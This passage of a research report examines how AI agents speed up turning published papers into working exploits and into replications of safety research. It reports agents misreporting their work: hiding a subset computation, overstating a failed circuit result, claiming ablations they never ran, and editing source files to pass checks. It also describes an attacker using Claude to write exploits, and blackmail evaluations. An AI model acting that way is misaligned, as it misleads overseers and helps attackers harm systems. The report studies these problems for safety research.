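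*Aftershock* (2026) studies adaptation directly, by carrying Linux kernel flaws over to Android phones. It caps spending at $1,250 per experiment, about 300 times the average cost of a K-REPRO attempt. Actual spending may have been lower, but the cap gives some idea of how much more work the researchers expected.

Attackers also need a capable model, and getting access to one has become much easier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September, a model anyone could download also had strong exploit-building abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's Firefox results support their assessment.

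### Attacks on machine-learning systems

There is much less evidence on published attacks against machine-learning systems. *AttackPilot* (2025) uses agents to carry out inference attacks, which try to learn private facts about a model or its training data from the model's outputs. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that agents succeeded four to six times as often on exercise-like tasks as on real defense code.

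This gap suggests that adaptation is a large part of the work here too. Real defense code depends on specific library versions and on the rest of the program, while an exercise usually isolates the one idea an attacker needs. An agent's success rate on exercises could therefore greatly overstate how quickly it could use a new paper against a working system.

### From disclosure to the first attack

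Estimates of how fast real attackers move depend on the start and end dates researchers choose. Official disclosure can be too late a start date. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 vulnerabilities with public fixes and found that developers had posted the fix before disclosure in 97.1% of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. An agent that reads fixes could start building an attack during that gap.

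The end point matters as well. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) keeps the first public exploit separate from the first recorded attack, because publishing a proof of concept doesn't mean that anyone has used it. Other sources mix different events under the name "time to exploit", which partly explains why their figures are so far apart:

| Interval | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first public exploit, Zero Day Clock | 2.3 years (2018) | About 3 hours (early 2026) |
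| Median time to exploitation, European data | About 550 days (2019–2021) | 3 to 11 days, depending on severity (2024–2026) |
| Median from publication to evidence of attack, VulnCheck | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Median from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws, Rapid7 | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |

The first two rows come from *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), and they exaggerate the change. Both group vulnerabilities by year of publication, using data that ends on July 1, 2026. The longest delay before exploitation that the data can include is six months for a flaw published in 2026, compared with seven years for one from 2019. If attackers always exploited half of the flaws after ten days and the other half after 500, the true average would be 255 days for every year. The 2026 group would still show an average of ten, because the slower exploits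 wouldn't have happened yet.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, written for the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), mostly avoids this problem because it groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared. It shows a smaller fall, from 120 days to 80. This may not mean that attackers work faster, because when researchers disclose many more flaws, a larger share of those available to attack are new, which alone can lower the median.

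Rapid7's interval is much shorter, probably because Rapid7 looks at serious, newly disclosed flaws, while VulnCheck includes old ones that attackers have only recently begun to use. Cyber Daily's *Exploitation timelines dropped, vulnerabilities surged in 2025* (2026) reports the fall to five days. According to Rapid7 (2026), the number of serious new flaws with confirmed attacks also rose from 71 to 146.

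Garrity's counts are the best evidence against a sudden jump in attacks in early 2026. About 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of published vulnerabilities had grown by 45% in six months, so attackers became less likely to exploit any given flaw quickly. Attacks on 23% of the exploited flaws began on or before the day of publication, so the catalog entry can't have enabled them.

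An attack enters these figures only after someone notices it, which can take months, and the figures end in June, before GLM-5.3 came out. They show that rapid exploitation hadn't become much more common by mid-2026, but not what happened once capable models were easier to get.

Defenders are taking longer to patch. Tenable (2026), summarizing Verizon's annual report on data breaches, gives a median time to patch of 43 days, up from 32. In the invented example, an agent would cut the attacker's total from 70 days to 41, two days less than that median. Saving a few weeks matters most in cases like this, where the attacker would otherwise finish after the typical defender had patched.

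### The attacks of autumn 2026

In early November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that companies were fixing vulnerabilities at record rates but that experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements may be true, because attackers can use AI for break-ins they would have carried out anyway.

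The NCSC said that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower costs largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Attackers with ready-made software don't need an agent to implement a paper, so turning papers into code probably explains only a small part of the rise in AI-driven attacks.

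In a case described by Lawfare, an attacker gave Claude vague instructions, and the agent looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code, checked that it had gained access and collected data. Of these five tasks, only writing the exploit code is implementation. The others mostly involve finding and adapting to a target, or carrying out the attack itself.

The two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, are a different case because researchers found them in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation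 confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Someone had a working attack within five days, but widespread use didn't follow immediately. This fits the idea that implementation is no longer the slowest step, though five days is a short time in which to expect mass attacks. Defenders also reacted unusually quickly to this vulnerability, which got much more attention than most. The BBC, among others, temporarily limited access to its sites.

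The other steps may soon get faster too. On December 1, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organizations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) attributes this warning to two AI models having solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built for testing hacking ability. The network contained no deliberately planted flaw. If that ability carries over to real networks, agents could shorten adaptation as well as implementation.

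### Whether to publish

Researchers debated whether to publish dangerous techniques long before agents could implement them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. It helps attackers if they can apply the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it otherwise, and it helps defenders if it leads them to a solution that works and is easy to spread.

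Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosing software flaws often favors defenders, at least after the developer has had time to prepare a fix. A patch can remove the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of computers. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete defense was to replace the lock system. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and society can't easily stop people from recognizing each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases.

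They argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. AI agents extend this zone to less skilled people, who can now ask an agent to write a program they couldn't write themselves. Withholding the code used to keep a technique from many of these people, though not all. In 2019, two master's students rebuilt a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile. Withholding code now protects even less, as *ReproBAIT* found for the simpler biological tools.

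Agents could also reduce what attackers gain from publication, if the agents can discover a technique without reading about it. This is already plausible for many software flaws, but less so for an original scientific idea.

The main counterargument is that defenders can use the same agents to test whether a published flaw affects their own systems and whether a patch removes it. This could help a lot, because *PoCEvolve* found that 70.2% of fixes contained no test files. In *NICE*, once an agent has written a reproduction, defenders can rerun it cheaply without a language model. Ullah and colleagues released CVE-GENIE's code, arguing that it would help defenders more than attackers.

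This reply is strong for testing but weaker for repair. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a report whose title describes frontier models' patches as "often" flawed. An attacker can try again after a failed attempt, but a bad patch can take a hospital's computers offline. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that an NCSC official made a similar point in September, saying that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

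Even a perfect patch takes time to reach the affected machines. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a relatively fast Windows update service takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and Mythos Preview could have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before then. Patches often take much longer to reach industrial equipment and medical devices. Agents therefore strengthen the case for disclosure where updates are fast and automatic, but weaken it where updates are slow or manual.

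Staying silent about a flaw in open-source software doesn't really keep it secret, because the published fix reveals it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

Deciding what to publish is harder when a technique has no easy defense. Researchers could give defenders the details first, or publish detection tools before the attack, but neither helps much if defenders can't do anything practical in response. Withholding just the code will often delay attackers only briefly, so researchers may have to withhold part of the method too. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework deliberately excludes the wider benefits of open research, so a publication that is bad for security could still be worthwhile.

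## What automated replication does for AI safety research

Agents that help attackers use a published technique can also help AI safety researchers, because much safety research begins with rebuilding another group's experiment.

### Safety work that starts from someone else's paper

Researchers often want to know whether a finding holds for other models. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Outsiders can't rerun that experiment because they have neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI rebuilt it with open models so they could study why the effect occurs.

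Some safety researchers adapt a published evaluation to a new setting. *Agentic Misalignment*, for example, tests whether a model will resort to blackmail or corporate espionage when it faces replacement or a conflict with its goals. *When does Claude sabotage code?* adapts the test to programming tasks. Anyone who proposes a new safety method also has to implement older methods as baselines, and a badly built baseline makes the new method look better than it is.

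Few people have time to replicate papers. In *zroe1's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, zroe1 called a popular paper "mostly false" and said its statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation setup. zroe1 didn't name the paper, so readers can't check the claim. zroe1 offered to do replications full time after graduating, given some funding, and a reader offered up to $500 for one.

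Interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a model, may suit agents especially well. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls it a "dream problem" for them. The experiments need only a model and some compute, and a researcher can test a proposed mechanism by removing it from the model.

### What happened when agents tried

PaperBench includes one such study, on how preference training (which teaches a model to favor the answers people prefer) makes a language model less toxic. Its rubric has 96 leaves, of which 36 are about code, 44 about execution and 16 about results. These are the scores from early 2025:

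| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, unable to stop early | 27.2% | 44.0% | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% | 22.2% | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| o1 | 0.0% | 13.2% | 23.1% | 12.1% |
| o3-mini, unable to stop early | 9.3% | 6.4% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unable to stop early | 4.1% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| o3-mini | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
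| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| R1 | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The top three agents' averages on this paper are within six points of their averages over all 20 papers, so this paper doesn't seem unusually hard or easy. The best agent's score more than doubled from one run to another, so a single attempt is an unreliable measure of performance.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, looked at the mistakes in more detail. They had an agent replicate ten published findings, mostly about interpretability, and investigate ten open-ended questions. They added ten repositories written by people. A second agent, MechEvalAgent, then inspected and reran all 30 projects.

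One replication studied how a model predicts acronyms. The agent's code calculated a key metric on only the first 20 examples and got 0.66, while the full dataset gave 0.72. The agent didn't disclose this in its report. Another replication looked for a circuit (a small group of model components that does a particular job) that works out which person a sentence refers to. A good circuit should preserve most of the model's performance when it works alone. This one preserved −4.2%, yet the agent reported that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion it remembered from training. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan also warns of agents that claim to have run ablations when their code shows otherwise.

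More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. This is less serious than it sounds, because the checks counted minor errors and a project had to pass in all three evaluation runs. The human-written repositories also had problems, and one lacked the code for attacks its paper reported.

Agents can also copy an answer by remembering published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that an agent's explanations looked competitive with those of experts on six published circuit analyses. But the agent may have remembered or guessed the findings, and the experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete. The paper proposes a test based on whether components are interchangeable, which doesn't require a published answer.

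The best results come from agents that try to improve a measurable safety score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and saw the scores.

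The top method for each of the ten problems also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, though, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts.

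In 30 more runs, an agent started with one of the researchers' ideas. Much as in replicating a paper, it had to implement the idea faithfully and fill in whatever the proposal left out before trying to improve on it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, so the agents could use a written idea but gained no measurable advantage from it.

### Errors that look like good news

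In capability research, which aims to improve what models can do, a broken implementation usually lowers the score, which gives the team a reason to look for the cause. A broken safety test can instead produce the result the team hoped for, because a dangerous behavior will seem absent if the code meant to trigger it doesn't work.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of test prompts. An agent that quietly runs only 20 prompts, as in the acronym replication, has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no dangerous answers. With 200 prompts, the chance falls to 2%.

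A technical choice can have the same effect. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, xplorer1 tried to reproduce it with the original settings but used QLoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights on a compressed model. The model showed what xplorer1 calls "code mode collapse" and no emergent misalignment. A model that answers everything with code gives no harmful advice, so a careless test could count it as safe. This is one blog post about one model, and QLoRA may not be the cause, but an agent short of memory could easily make the same substitution.

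Errors can also hide a method that works. Suppose a team is testing a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. If the agent's code reads the wrong layer, the probe may do no better than guessing. The team then drops the probe and never finds the mistake, because no one uses the probe again.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why such errors could be catastrophic. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose a wrong conclusion. But a wrong conclusion that an advanced AI system is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the error. They argue that honest mistakes by the agents could cause this without any sabotage, particularly if training has taught agents to produce work that looks right to human reviewers.

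Repeated tests are less reassuring when they tend to miss the same things. Suppose each of three replications has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous behavior. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three are run by copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, they all miss it one time in ten.

A known-answer check, which runs the code on a model known to show the behavior, is especially useful here. If the code doesn't detect the behavior in that model, finding nothing in another model is very little evidence that the behavior is absent.

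### How much time replication saves

Checks like these take time, which reduces what a team gains from an agent. Let *p* be the share of a project spent on implementation, *s* the number of times faster the agent makes it, and *c* the time spent checking the agent's code, as a share of the original project. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s + c)

If implementation takes 40% of a project and an agent makes it ten times faster, the whole project runs 1/(0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56 times as fast. If checking the agent's work adds 10% of the original project time, the speedup falls to 1/0.74 = 1.35 times. Halving the checking time would then raise it to 1.45, slightly more than the 1.43 from making the agent infinitely fast.

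Agents can do some of the checking. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check a project, while MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for projects written by agents. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and another 51 they missed. It missed the other 20, which is a good reason to keep a person involved. Early versions also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass.

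The formula assumes that the agent succeeds. If a person has to start the implementation over whenever the agent fails, the agent must succeed at least 35% of the time to avoid slowing the project down. Salunkhe and colleagues measured a 41% success rate for papers with everything released, which would make the project only 1.02 times as fast. Their best result for papers without code was 15%, which would make the project take 8% longer. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since a failed attempt often leaves useful code behind.

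Without the checking term, the formula is Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use it to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up in some parts of AI research might barely change the overall pace. In the example, the other 60% of the project doesn't speed up. That work includes choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding when to give up on an idea.

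### Two research questions and six days

Kapoor and Narayanan helped test whether agents can do that part too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers without letting them see the papers. The original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a top conference.

One was a safety research question from AISI about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the expected data.

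Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credits for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the internet. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

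Both papers were clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the AISI authors gave theirs a 2 and the Toronto authors gave theirs a 1. Both groups found the early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, and the agents produced a few minor findings of interest. Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways in which the work then went wrong:

- Poor judgment about what counts as publishable. The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented these weak negative results as findings.
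- Uncreative responses to problems. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- Failure to backtrack. The Toronto agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no good detector existed.
- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents used less than half of their model budget, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.
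- Instruction drift. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length early on, then ignored them. The AISI agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

The researchers repeated the Toronto question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had mostly used synthetic changes. Otherwise, it made many of the same mistakes. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

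Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team has also said publicly that runaway AI progress isn't imminent, and they acknowledge that this view could have affected the design. Still, the objections were about basic research decisions, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. The results are good evidence that mid-2026 agents could do the engineering for a project like this but not direct it.

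### Choosing experiments when the goal is clear

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reported a much more favorable result. It measured how well a model chooses experiments and learns from their results on eight AI research tasks, including one type about making models more resistant to adversarial prompts.

The tested model described each experiment to a separate agent, which always ran Claude Opus 4.8. That agent wrote all the code, ran it and reported back. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 GPU. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each task with the same coding agent and GPU time, and the best expert attempt became the baseline.

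The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (expert's GPU hours) / (model's GPU hours), to reach the same score

The multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs, so it is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

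These results differ from those of Kirgis and colleagues partly because of the models. They used Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of only 0.84 on the *TasteVal* tasks, so it was slightly worse than the best experts even with a clear goal. The type of task probably matters too, since *TasteVal* provides a score that shows when an idea has failed, while the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like.

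Jaffe and Sherburn tested the value of that score by hiding it on four tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts in the comparison could still see their scores, so it isn't clear how much hiding them would have hurt the experts' results.

Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment with another seed, a habit that would be risky in safety work. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs before they trusted a small improvement. Neither the experts' submissions nor the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a truly new component.

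If the result carries over to real projects, the gain is larger than from faster coding alone. Suppose experiments take up half of the remaining 60% in the earlier example, and a model like Opus 5.5 makes them run 2.3 times faster. With checking still at 10%, the overall speed-up rises from 1.35 to 1.75.

### Does safety or capability research gain more?

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* builds on his earlier argument that people should try extremely hard to use AI labor on the alignment problem. Chen and colleagues (a different group from AiScientist's) are optimistic about the part of that problem that benchmarks can measure. They say human research time still limits progress there, and their agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while they paid researchers $150 an hour. They propose that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people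 refine the best ones.

If a safety team is short of engineering time, it should gain more from automated replication than most teams. Suppose implementation takes up 60% of the team's project time. If agents make implementation ten times faster and checking their work adds 10% of the original project time, the team finishes projects 1.79 times faster. A capability team that spends 40% of its time on implementation, and adds only 2% for checking because it can check most results against a benchmark, would finish 1.52 times faster.

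Bowkis and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that this advantage will last. Capability researchers can train a model, measure it and try again, but safety researchers usually can't measure directly whether an advanced model would do something harmful, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results mean. In the example, the safety team's advantage disappears once checking takes 20% of the original project time.

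*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* warns of "tasteless autoresearch" that improves capabilities but not safety. It gave models the main claim of each of four safety papers and asked for up to 64 follow-up experiments. Together, the models proposed all eight of the experiments in one paper but only two of the seven in another. Four papers are too few to support firm conclusions, and a proposed experiment could be sensible even if it isn't in the original paper.

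People find these judgments difficult too. For the Anthropic benchmark TASTE, researchers rated proposals for AI safety research. The benchmark's creators report that these ratings agreed with those of outside colleagues better than chance only after the raters had discussed them, and only when the raters felt strongly confident. Training an agent to make good judgments is hard when experts disagree about which judgments are good.

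Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, such as making AI systems more efficient, but they doubt that this will lead to explosive progress in AI overall. But when Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the estimated chance that better experimental judgment alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that small tasks with quick scoring represent frontier research.

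Automated replication so far seems to help capability research more than safety research, because agents do best on tasks with clear scores and capability researchers have more of these. But some safety work has clear scores too, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that agents can already speed it up. The later version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Safety teams could therefore gain a lot by building better tests, as long as they don't neglect the dangers that are hardest to measure.
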